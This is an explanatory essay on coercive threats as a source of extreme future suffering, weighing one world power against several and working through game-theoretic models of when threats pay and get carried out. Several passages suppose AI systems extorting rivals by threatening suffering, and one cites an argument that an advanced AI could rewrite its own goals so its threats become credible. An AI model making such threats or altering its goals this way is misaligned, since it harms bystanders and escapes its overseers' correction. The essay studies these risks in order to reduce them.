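# Threats to Create Suffering in a World of Rival Powers

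## Threats, extreme suffering and the number of powers

A coercive threat is a commitment to harm someone, or something they care about, unless they comply. Rulers have long made such threats, for example by holding hostages. A small group of researchers who study the worst ways the future could go think such threats might one day cause unprecedented suffering. Future states or artificial intelligence (AI) systems may be able to hurt far larger populations than anyone can today, and rivals who bargain hard sometimes carry out their threats. A single world power would seem to avoid this problem because it would have nobody to bargain with. If the argument is right, it is a reason not to divide power, which people usually defend as a safeguard.

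Suppose two powers, North and South, are bargaining over a territory. North rules several million people whom South cares about, perhaps because they share its religion. North has no quarrel with these people, but it announces that it will make their lives miserable unless South gives up the territory. If South yields, nobody gets hurt and North gets the territory. If South refuses, North must either back down or inflict suffering that it never wanted for its own sake.

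North is the threatener here and South is the target. The victims would be the millions in between, who have no part in the bargaining and no way to comply. If North goes ahead after South's refusal, that is an executed threat. A government that persecuted the same people out of hatred might do as much harm, but its cruelty would not depend on South's answer.

### Threats, trades and deterrents

A threat can look a lot like an offer to trade, as in "pay me and I will leave these people alone." Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill distinguish the two in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat lots of animals to extract resources from Bob, which she then spends on things he considers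 worthless. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whereas both sides in an ordinary trade are glad the other was there.

The test is harder to apply than it sounds. One of the essay's examples of trading for moral reasons is buying a caged bird to set it free. If the seller trapped the bird for the pet trade, the buyer has rescued it and everyone is content. But a seller might trap birds only because soft-hearted people pay to release them. The exchange looks the same, yet by this buyer's own standards it would have been better if the seller had never gone trapping. The cases differ in what the seller would have done if there were no such buyers, which an outsider often cannot tell. This would immediately make it difficult to outlaw threats while leaving trade alone.

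North is using its threat to compel South to hand something over. South might respond with a deterrent threat, saying it will retaliate if North harms the population. North can comply with that threat by leaving things as they are. Tobias Baumann, who has written several of the basic texts on this subject, draws a similar distinction between extortion and retaliatory threats in *Research priorities for preventing threats*, and leaves open which would account for more of the harm. Deterrent threats are often useful. Criminal law depends on them, and Baumann thinks the illegality of extortion is plausibly the main thing that keeps it in check today. But if a deterrent threat fails, the power that made it faces the same choice as North, to back down or to do the harm. The distinction also depends on what each party thinks it owns. If both powers believe the territory is already theirs, each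 will regard its own threat as defence and the other's as blackmail.

### What counts as a suffering risk

The harm in the North and South case would be an atrocity but would fall well short of a suffering risk, or s-risk. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small organisation devoted to these risks, gives the usual definition of an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts (DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*). The literature has two standards for what counts as significant. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, an early public talk on the idea, measured significance against the suffering that one should expect the future to hold anyway. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, measured it against the past, and required severe suffering that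 vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. On Daniel's version, the more suffering one already expects, the more an event must cause to qualify.

Both thresholds are very high. According to figures DiGiovanni cites, farmers and slaughterhouses killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) does not count even this as an s-risk, because the amount of suffering would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Nothing one country could do to another's co-religionists comes near that. The literature therefore often discusses space settlement and minds that run on computers, where the number of sufferers could be large enough, though philosophers still dispute whether such minds could suffer.

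Baumann sorts s-risks by how they arise. Incidental s-risks are by-products, as when the most efficient way of making something hurts a great many beings. Natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets, need no powerful agent. In agential s-risks, an agent causes harm on purpose, and Baumann's main examples are sadism, hatred and revenge. Threats fit a little awkwardly among these because a threatener may not want anyone to suffer. According to DiGiovanni, AI systems in conflict may create harm as a tactic even if none of them values it for its own sake, and all of them may end up worse off. The harm is still deliberate, so threats are agential s-risks, with leverage as the motive.

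### One power or several

A multipolar world has several powers, none of which can dictate to the others. Its opposite is a single controller, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. "Threat" here means any danger to the agency's rule, whether or not it involves coercion. It does not cover threats against other things the agency cares about. A power that nobody can overthrow could therefore still be coerced, because it may care about something that somebody else can hurt.

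A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise did not intervene. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code, if everyone followed it and it coordinated their behaviour closely enough. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify while independent space colonies were within reach.

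In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann suggests that enforcing a few basic rules, including one against threatening deliberate harm, would plausibly help to prevent the worst outcomes even among factions with bitterly opposed values. A world of many factions that reliably and permanently enforced such a rule on everyone would have moved a long way towards being a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. The choice between one power and many is therefore largely about whether anything above the rival powers can bind them, and it is less stark than a choice between one tyrant and many free peoples.

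Bostrom's case for a singleton was that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. His list includes arms races, a wasteful rush to colonise space, extreme inequality and evolutionary pressure towards dystopia, but not extortion. He also warned that a bad singleton could bring down the whole civilisation, with no rival left to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

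### Where the claim comes from

The claim about threats developed among researchers on suffering risks (s-risks), who wrote little about it at first. Baumann's 2018 typology covers it in a single sentence, which describes how agents in an escalating conflict might threaten to bring about worst-case outcomes to force the other side to yield. Baumann offered all the typology's scenarios as informed guesses and warned that together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks. *Research priorities for preventing threats* goes further and ranks threats among the most plausible ways for s-risks to come about, though it lists as an open question whether serious threats are too unlikely to matter.

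The Center on Long-Term Risk then made the idea one of its main subjects. In the center's research agenda, written in 2019 and 2020, Jesse Clifton argues that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering is weighted by probability, so an unlikely event can dominate the total if it is bad enough. Clifton also considers what would follow if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, left one dominant actor or several. Clifton judges one dominant actor preferable at first sight for avoiding failures of cooperation, since conflict becomes less likely, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance".

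That qualification leaves out the period when rivals are still struggling for the top position. Clifton also immediately doubts that the matter is so simple, because scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s, without agreement, over which distributions of power are safest. The agenda treats this as a question for research, so the best-known source for the claim that a single power is the remedy gives it only qualified support.

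Moorhouse and MacAskill came to the problem of threats while asking whether people who disagree about morality could still reach an excellent future by trading, with each group giving up what it values little for what it values a lot. They found that the possible gains are enormous, but they think threats are the main danger to such a future. Forethought's essay ends with the warning that value-destroying threats could make it worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not specialists in suffering risks, and their argument does not depend on the view that preventing suffering matters more than everything else. Their concern therefore gives some independent support for worrying about threats, though they say they have not looked into threats in any depth.

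### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. In a multipolar world, a power can sometimes gain by threatening to harm beings that a rival cares about.
2. Threateners will carry out some of these threats.
3. With advanced technology, the harm could be vast enough to count as an s-risk.
4. A single controller has no rival to bargain with, so it neither makes such threats nor receives them.
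5. Divided power therefore has a worst case of its own, which a single controller avoids.

Under the first premise, North's threat works only because South cares about suffering. In most of the scenarios that worry researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, more concern for suffering improves the outcome. But Baumann notes that it may make the outcome worse for agential s-risks, presumably because a threatener can exploit that concern.

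The second premise needs explaining, because once South has refused, North gains nothing by hurting the population and may lose a good deal. If each side could predict the other perfectly, North would make the threat only when it foresaw that South would surrender, and so would never have to carry it out. The premise therefore requires either that one side mispredicts the other or that North is bound by a commitment to continue when it would rather stop.

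Moorhouse and MacAskill give most of the reasons why the third premise would matter even if threats were rarely carried out. On many moral views, a bad thing weighs more than a good thing of the same size, and some bad things may take fewer resources to create than the goods that would compensate for them. In either case, a small share of the future's resources, used to carry out threats, could cancel most of the value of the rest. They add that value could also be lost without any suffering, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could hand over most of what they own to people who are willing, even if no one carries out a threat.

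The argument depends heavily on premise four, which looks true by definition but holds only if a power that cannot lose its position also has nothing else that an outsider or a subject could hold hostage.

The conclusion is only that divided power opens a particular route to disaster. How likely that route is, and whether concentrated power opens worse ones, remain open questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves list concentration of power as an obstacle to a good future, on the ground that a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. The argument about threats also differs from the familiar worry that rival powers fight. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or several, suggests that humanity could be a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AI systems. Those casualties would be a side effect of war, whereas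 the argument about threats concerns suffering used as a means of coercion. The worry about war is itself open to dispute. In the comments under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader blames the Mongol conquests on lopsided power, and is told in reply that costly wars become more likely when many actors are evenly matched.

### Why so little is public

Moorhouse and MacAskill call public writing on threats "very limited" because just learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, so people who work on it are reluctant to spread what they find. The worry is reasonable, since a bargainer who had never thought of using a third party's suffering as leverage might get the idea from a paper meant to prevent it.

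Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that fewer than 50 people in the world were working explicitly on s-risks of any kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the group lost both its executive director and its research director within a year and was looking for $400,000. One of the group's two main research topics is how to get AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a bargaining game is played that leave every party at least as well off as under default play. The review also mentions work on when and how to intervene against s-risks, much of which "remains non-public".

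Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strong the unpublished case is, and have no good reason to accept it without seeing it. The public estimates of probability are guesses. 80,000 Hours considers outcomes worse than extinction very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. The LessWrong post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* says that rival AI systems are very likely and that a single failure of coordination among them could start a war. It puts the chance of an s-risk somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. Neither estimate is specific to threats. Baumann also lists more basic questions as open, including which game-theoretic model fits threats best and whether an advanced AI could bind itself to carry one out. But the general logic of coercion has been public for decades in game theory and the study of war, and most of what anyone can check about this argument has to come from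 those fields.

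## When threatening to cause suffering pays

The argument's first premise is that a power can sometimes gain by threatening to harm beings that a rival cares about. Baumann's short post *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses an example about money to explore when such threats pay. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and every dollar matters equally to them. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

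### Baumann's three ratios

The example can end in three ways.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| a: Bob complies | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| b: nothing happens | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| c: Alice carries out the threat | $9,500 | $0 |

"Nothing happens" means that Alice either never makes the threat or backs down after Bob refuses. Alice most wants Bob to comply, and Bob most wants Alice to leave him alone, but the worst outcome for both is Alice carrying out the threat.

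Baumann writes a1 for the threatener's payoff in outcome a and a2 for the target's, labels the payoffs in the other two outcomes the same way, and combines all six into three ratios.

- r1 = (a1 − b1) / (b1 − c1). This compares what Alice gains if the threat works with what she loses if she carries it out. Here it is 1,000 / 500 = 2.
- r2 = (b2 − a2) / (a2 − c2). This compares what Bob loses by giving in with how much more he loses if he refuses and Alice presses the button. Here it is 1,000 / 9,000, or about 0.11.
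- t = (b2 − c2) / (b1 − c1). This compares the harm to Bob with the cost to Alice of doing it. Here it is 10,000 / 500 = 20.

A threat is more attractive when r1 and t are high and r2 is low. As a rule of thumb, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r1 is above 1, r2 is below 1 and t is above 1, and thinks one unfavourable ratio is enough to spoil it. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, r1 would fall to 0.2 and she would be risking far more than she could gain. If she demanded $9,000, r2 would rise to 9, and paying would save Bob so little that he might as well refuse. Baumann's real-world example is the Cold War, when neither superpower could sensibly demand money from the other under threat of nuclear attack. The harm would have been enormous compared with the ransom, but r1 was low because the other side could retaliate.

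The case that t matters is weaker. Baumann imagines a button that destroys all of Alice's money along with Bob's, which makes t equal to 1 and the threat hard to believe. But r1 also drops to 0.1 in this version, so the example does not show that t matters on its own.

Baumann doesn't derive the cut-offs, but some arithmetic suggests where they might come from. Suppose Alice is sure to press the button if Bob refuses. Then she gains on average by making the threat if the chance that Bob gives in is above 1 / (1 + r1), which is one in three. Bob does better by giving in if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is above r2 / (1 + r2), which is one in ten. When either ratio equals 1, the corresponding chance is one half. The conditions on r1 and r2 therefore amount to checking whether the threat would still make sense if each side thought the other's response was a coin toss.

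Real adversaries may know more than that, and then the rule can fail. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) sets out to disprove the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the one who carries it out. In one game, two sides in a crisis can each escalate or hold back. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. A threat to escalate looks poor by Baumann's measures, with r1 at 0.2 and t at 1. But if one side first removes its option to hold back, and the other can see this, the other gives way, because losing 1 is better than losing 5. Baumann asks how credibility fits into the framework but leaves the question open.

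Making one ratio more favorable to the threatener can make the other less favorable. Baumann points out that if Alice asked for only $10, r2 would be about 0.001 and Bob might well pay, but r1 would fall to 0.02 because Alice would be risking $500 to gain $10. Threatening greater harm also gives the target more reason to comply, but it lowers r1 because the threat costs more to carry out. Baumann therefore doubts that threateners would always choose the largest threat available, though the post gives no formal account of how they would choose.

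The ratio t also depends on the units used for each person's losses. The other two ratios, r1 and r2, each compare one person's stakes with the same person's other stakes, so the units cancel out, but t divides Bob's loss by Alice's. If we counted Bob's losses in cents and Alice's in dollars, t would jump from 20 to 2,000 while r1 and r2 stayed the same. With money, we can avoid this by counting both losses in dollars, but utilities have no natural common unit. If one power wants territory and another wants animals to live well, there is no fact about whether t is above 1 until someone decides how to compare their losses. One way is to ask how much of a resource they both use each side would give up to avoid its loss.

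### How threats shift a bargain

That is roughly what game theorists do when they assume the parties can transfer money. The mathematician John Nash supplied the standard model. In *The Bargaining Problem*, he imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's preferences. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended this to situations where threats can play a role. It works out how the ability to make threats changes the terms of a deal, not whether a particular demand will succeed.

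Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a simple version in which the sides can transfer money to each other and bargain in two stages. First, each side declares what it will do if talks break down, and the two declarations determine what each would end up with. Then the sides cooperate to produce as much as they can and split equally the gain over what they would have had after a breakdown.

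Call the total they can produce together s, and call their payoffs after a breakdown d1 and d2. The first side then gets

d1 + ½(s − d1 − d2) = ½s + ½(d1 − d2)

and the other side gets ½s − ½(d1 − d2). Only the difference between d1 and d2 affects the split. If a breakdown would cost both sides an extra 1,000, the settlement stays the same. What helps a side is a threat that would leave its opponent further behind, even if it would also leave that side poorer.

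Suppose North and South have 100 to divide and get nothing if talks fail. They split it evenly. Now suppose North can impose a loss of 60 on South by taking a loss of 5 itself. A breakdown would leave North at −5 and South at −60, a difference of 55, so North gets 50 plus half that difference, or 77.5. If South can do the same to North, the difference is zero and they split the 100 evenly again.

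| Who can make the threat | If talks fail (North, South) | Settlement (North, South) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| North only | −5, −60 | 77.5, 22.5 |
| Both | −65, −65 | 50, 50 |

When both sides can threaten, they reach the same deal as when neither can, but each now loses 65 if they fail to agree. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point about war in *The Diplomacy of Violence*: "opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." Being able to retaliate may make an enemy less willing to hurt you, but it doesn't reduce the pain if the enemy goes ahead.

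In Nash's model the parties always reach a deal, so neither loses the 65. Suppose instead that one negotiation in ten breaks down for some reason outside the model. North and South would then average 45 each without threats, and 38.5 each if both had threats. Both would be better off without threats, but neither would want to give up its own while the other kept one, because its share of a deal would fall from 50 to 22.5.

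This model gives some support to Baumann's third condition. North's threat increases its share by half the difference between the harm (60) and the cost (5), so the threat is worth making whenever the harm exceeds the cost, that is, whenever t, measured in money, is above 1. Slantchev's crisis has a different result because only one side can commit itself, and it does so before the other moves, whereas in Nash's version both sides commit at the same stage.

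Nash's model is more worrying than Baumann's on the size of threats. If North could do twice the harm at twice the cost, the formula would give it 105 out of 100, so South would hand over the whole sum plus 5 of its own. Nothing in the formula limits the size of the threat, because nobody expects to carry it out. Once there is a real chance of having to do so, Baumann's reason for restraint applies again, and its strength depends on how much the harm would cost North.

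One objection is that South should ignore a threat that North would regret carrying out. Kohlberg and Neyman address this with a small game. The first player can cooperate, which gives it 1 and the second player 5, or wreck everything, which leaves both with nothing. In ordinary non-cooperative analysis, wrecking is an empty threat because the first player would lose by it, so the payoffs stay at 1 and 5. In Nash's solution the threat counts, and the players end up with 3 each. If wrecking would instead leave the first player with −1, it ends up with 2.5 and the second player with 3.5. Nash's results therefore show what threats are worth if the parties take them seriously, but not whether the parties would do so. The results do not depend much on the details of Nash's procedure, though. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) found that all the major solutions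 of this kind agree for two parties with full information and transferable payoffs.

With more parties, threats are less likely to cancel out. The working paper behind the published article, Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), considers a regulator whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything. The power to refuse for no good reason is worth about 25% of everything they produce. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%. If approval from either one is enough, the figure drops to 8.5%, because one refusal no longer stops production. A population that any of several powers could hurt is more like the case where both regulators must approve, because each power can do the damage alone. If so, adding powers would increase the total they can extract through threats from those who want to protect the population,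 though by less each time.

### Why altruists are exposed

None of these models includes the victims, so how much they suffer has no direct effect on the outcome. Baumann's button destroys Bob's own money. In the bargain between North and South, the loss of 60 could be damage to South's cities or the misery of South's co-religionists under North's rule. The result is the same either way, because 60 is just what South would give up to prevent the loss.

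The same is true of Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of Alice, Bob and the mistreated animals. Bob counts the animals' pain as his own loss, so in Baumann's notation c2 is very low. Alice does not mind what happens to them, so carrying out the threat takes her only some effort. If Bob stopped caring, c2 would rise to equal b2. He would then rather see the threat carried out than give up anything to prevent it, so the threat would not work, even though the animals would suffer just as much if Alice carried it out. Schelling noted that a driver can bully other drivers at a junction by threatening a collision, but cannot do this to an unmanned vehicle. A threat to hurt others likewise fails against someone indifferent to the victims, however much that person cares about other things.

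Schelling also argued that a coercer has to know what the adversary values and convince the adversary that the harm depends on whether it gives in. Altruists are likely to make the first requirement easy to meet without meaning to, because they tend to talk about the causes they want others to care about. The second requirement gives them some protection. In Baumann's model, Bob pays once and keeps the rest of his money, but paying would look much less attractive if he expected Alice to make the same threat every year.

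A target must also have something that the threatener wants and the target can hand over. In one of Baumann's examples, Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice has a button that would cancel the degree and erase his memory of it. She could hurt him badly, but she could not extort him, because he could not give her the degree. An altruist with no resources is safe from extortion for the same reason. A party is exposed if it has power and cares about beings it cannot fully protect.

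The size of the threat such a party would face depends on how its concern grows with the number of victims. A threatener has a strong reason to endanger a million victims rather than a thousand if its target would mind a thousand times as much, but little reason if the target would mind hardly more. Forethought's essay describes values that give distant and future beings full weight, and give outcomes weight in proportion to their scale, as very unusual today, though more common among altruists. It suggests these values might spread because people adopt them after reflecting with the help of superintelligent advisers, or because people who are already very rich turn to whichever of their preferences more money can still satisfy. If these values spread, more of the powerful would be vulnerable to threats on the largest scale. They would also have more reason to want resources without limit,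 which could make some of them threateners.

Similar conditions favour moral trade and threats. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Claudia has more to gain from trading with either of them than they have from trading with each other, because she can give up things that matter to them and not to her. For the same reason, she could damage those things without minding. Baumann points out that when people share values, a threat is more likely to hurt the person making it as well.

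If altruists are also less willing to make threats, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, they may be stuck in the one-sided case in the table, with 22.5 instead of 50. But they could restore the balance without hurting bystanders if they had some way to make the threatener lose something, such as money or territory.

### Powers with unrelated values

In the cases so far, one party has cared about suffering, but a sceptic can object that future rivals may not. For example, one AI system might want to prove as many theorems as possible, and another might want to fill space with a particular kind of crystal. The crystal-maker could threaten to destroy the theorem-prover's computers, and the theorem-prover could threaten to destroy the crystals. They might extort each other indefinitely, and carry out many of their threats, without causing anything a human would recognise as suffering.

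The objection seems right in that case. A threat has to involve something the target dislikes, and neither system dislikes suffering. They might still cause much of it as a by-product of their plans or of a war between them, but they would have no reason to use it as leverage. So worlds with several powers whose goals are all alien to ours may be terrible for other reasons, but they should not add much to the risk from threats to cause suffering.

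The objection works only if every power worth threatening is indifferent to suffering. The theorem-prover could not use suffering to threaten the crystal-maker, but it could use it to threaten us. A target that cares might be a human government, an AI system acting for people, or a system whose developers gave it some human values and got others wrong. The threatener does not have to share those values or understand why anyone holds them. It only has to know that the target would give something up to prevent the harm. Being indifferent is an advantage to the threatener, because it then has less reason not to carry out the threat.

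The risk should therefore be highest in worlds where some powers care about suffering and others care much less or not at all. If no power cares about suffering, threats to cause it are useless. If every power cares equally about the same victims, carrying out such a threat also hurts the power that made it. It is hard to say whether getting one more AI system to care about suffering would raise or lower the risk, because it could deter that system from making such threats but also make it a target for others.

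A power might also value sentient beings without caring how they feel, for instance because it relies on their work. A rival could then gain leverage by threatening to kill or disable them. Their suffering would not strengthen the threat unless it reduced their output, so threats of this kind lead to suffering only as a side effect.

A narrower version of the objection also applies to targets that do care. Even an altruistic power has other things to lose, such as territory, computers and trade, and a threatener can go after those instead. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider threats to destroy or withhold good things. They find these less concerning because causing specific harms generally seems to give more leverage for the same resources, though they present this as a judgement and don't argue for it at length. Schelling's original preface to *Arms and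 Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power*, partly supports them. Schelling observed that destroying is easier than creating, so a country can destroy more with twenty billion dollars of nuclear weapons than it can create with the same amount of foreign investment. That would explain why a power might prefer threats to offers of reward, but not why it would threaten suffering rather than other kinds of damage, since burning down a house is also easier than building one.

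What a power threatens will depend on its target. Most states today put their own survival and territory well ahead of the welfare of strangers, so a rival has more obvious things to threaten. A state that thought preventing suffering mattered more than anything else would be much more vulnerable to threats to create it.

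## Why threats get carried out

If South gives in to North's threat, nobody gets hurt. So even if threats to cause suffering often benefit the threatener, they add little to the suffering in the world unless some fail and the threatener carries them out.

It is not obvious why anyone would carry out a threat. In Baumann's example, if Bob refuses to pay and Alice spends $500 to press her button, they have $9,500 between them instead of $20,000. Both would have done better if Bob had paid any sum below $10,000, or if he had paid nothing and Alice had not pressed the button.

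### Why the two sides fail to agree

Wars raise a similar puzzle, because they destroy things the two sides could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, imagined two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than $30. Popular explanations of war, such as the lack of a world government, don't make clear why states miss these deals. Fearon thought three things could explain it: private information that states have a motive to misrepresent, an inability to commit to a deal, and stakes that can't be divided.

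Carrying out a threat is even harder to explain than fighting, because a state that goes to war might at least win the territory. Fearon's explanations can show how two rational powers reach the point where South refuses, but not why North would then carry out its threat.

Private information is probably the most important of the three for threats. Suppose Alice's button destroys an heirloom of Bob's, and only Bob knows what it is worth to him. As far as Alice can tell, any value from $0 to $10,000 is equally likely. Suppose also that she is bound to press the button if he refuses, and that he knows this. He will then pay if she demands less than the heirloom is worth to him, so a demand of D dollars has a D/10,000 chance of failing. Alice's expected gain is

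(1 − D/10,000) × D − (D/10,000) × 500

Her expected gain is highest when she demands $4,750, which Bob will refuse 47.5% of the time. If she asked for very little, Bob would be very unlikely to refuse, but she would gain very little. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, her best demand would fall to $2,500 and the chance of refusal to 25%. Fearon proved a general version of this result for war. A state that cannot find out how much its rival minds fighting will usually demand enough to create some risk of war, unless it minds fighting too much itself.

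Bob can't fix this by telling Alice what the heirloom is worth, because he would call it worthless whatever the truth was. The states in Fearon's examples mostly exaggerate how much they care, to seem more willing to fight. A power facing threats against people it cares about instead wants to seem indifferent, so a threatener may not believe a power that really is indifferent.

Fearon's account of July 1914 shows how easily leaders dismiss true statements. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because Russia would have had reason to say it even if it were bluffing, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its troops, and that can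 bring war closer. A target that really is indifferent to the victims has a similar problem, because the most convincing way to prove its indifference is to let a threat be carried out.

The threatener can have secrets too. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that alone knows how much it would lose by carrying out a threat, for instance because third parties might react. The target may then mistake a serious threat for a bluff.

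Even two sides that know everything about each other can fail to agree if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. The target of a threat has most reason to doubt the promise that the threatener will stop once paid. If Bob expects Alice to keep coming back until he has paid $5,000, he should pay only if he thinks she is more than 50% likely to press the button, up from 10%.

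Shifts in power make such promises even harder to believe. Fearon argues that a declining state may start a war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. Similarly, South might refuse a demand it could easily meet if giving up the territory would make North stronger and the next demand larger. It would rather face the threat while it could still retaliate.

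Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of the three explanations. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne, but in principle they could take turns, or one could pay the other. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Threats might face a problem similar to indivisibility if the target refuses on principle ever to pay extortionists. It would then reject a demand for one dollar as firmly as a demand for a million, so lowering the demand would not help. But the obstacle would be the target's commitment, and the thing demanded could still be easy to divide.

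### How much refusal a threatener can afford

A threatener does not need to succeed every time. In terms of r1, the ratio of its possible gain to its possible loss, a threatener that is committed to going ahead profits on average whenever the chance of refusal is below

r1 / (1 + r1)

Alice expects to profit from the threat if the chance that she has to carry it out is below two thirds. Suppose the chance is 30%. She then expects to gain 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $500 = $550, while Bob expects to lose 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,700. The difference of $3,150 is the value the threat destroys on average, and Alice has no reason to care about most of it.

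The threshold rises quickly as the harm gets cheaper to cause.

| Cost to Alice of pressing the button | r1 | Threatening pays if the chance of refusal is below |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.2 | 17% |
| $500 | 2 | 67% |
| $50 | 20 | 95% |
| $5 | 200 | 99.5% |

In the simple model, a threatener that loses almost nothing by causing suffering would gain from making threats even if nearly every target refused, and nearly all of its threats would then end in harm. This is the model's most worrying result. But retaliation and damage to the threatener's reputation also count as losses, so it could lose a lot even if the harm itself took little effort.

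Bob can use the same threshold. If he convinced Alice beforehand that he would refuse more than two thirds of the time, she would expect to lose money by threatening him and would have no reason to do it. But if she had already committed herself, his firmness would only make her more likely to press the button.

### Whether a rational threatener would go ahead

The threshold depends on the assumption that Alice will press the button if Bob refuses. But once he has refused, pressing it would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rational person could do that. Much of their debate concerned nuclear deterrence, where a country threatens to retaliate even though retaliating would achieve nothing after an attack.

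In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that if a policy of retaliating offers a country the best prospects when it adopts the policy, then retaliating is rational even after deterrence has failed. On this view Alice should press the button, because pressing it is part of a policy from which she expected to gain $550.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka argued that a person can have an excellent reason to intend to retaliate but no good reason to retaliate. His later toxin puzzle illustrates this. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink it. Kavka thought that you could not form the intention if you knew you would have no reason to drink. By the same reasoning, Alice cannot sincerely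 intend to press the button if she knows she will have no reason to press it.

Gauthier later moved closer to this view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he argued that people should stick to a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. Someone who returns a favour as promised usually passes this test, because the whole exchange left them better off. Alice fails it, because pressing the button leaves her with $9,500 and she would have had $10,000 if she had never threatened Bob. Her case would be less clear if she made a living from threats, since making them might still leave her richer overall.

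Gauthier's later view seems right for a single threat, but it does little to protect the victims. If Alice knows she would back down, she has a reason to turn herself into someone who would not. Kavka saw this too, and concluded that a rational and decent person might have to corrupt themselves to deter an attack.

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) proposes that anger can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it, because people whose expectations have been disappointed may want to punish those responsible anyway. In an experiment, one side could send messages in some groups but not in others, and the paper reports that the results support the theory. An AI system might make its threats believable more deliberately. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström,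 2020) argues that an advanced system could have reason to rewrite its own goals so that others would believe its threats, or would see no point in blackmailing it. A system that had come to value carrying out its threats would no longer face Kavka's puzzle, because it would have a reason to follow through.

### Why higher stakes might make disaster rarer

In Alice's case, only one side can do damage. When both sides can stand firm or yield, game theorists often use a game called Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each player's loss from a crash is X, which is greater than 1.

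| | Second player yields | Second player stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| First player yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First player stands firm | 1, −1 | −X, −X |

A crash here stands for an executed threat. The game has two stable outcomes in which one player always stands firm and the other always yields, and a third in which both choose at random. Suppose the other player stands firm with probability p. Yielding then gives you −p on average, and standing firm gives you (1 − p) − pX. You are willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which happens when p = 1/X. Since the same is true for the other player, the chance that both stand firm is 1/X².

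| Cost of a crash (X) | Chance that each stands firm | Chance of a crash | Expected cost of crashes to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 |

Making a crash ten times worse makes it a hundred times rarer, so its expected harm falls. If real powers behaved like this, the most terrible threats would matter least. This is somewhat reassuring, and it fits the common view that nuclear weapons have made their owners more cautious. But the result depends on several assumptions, and quite small changes to them can reverse it.

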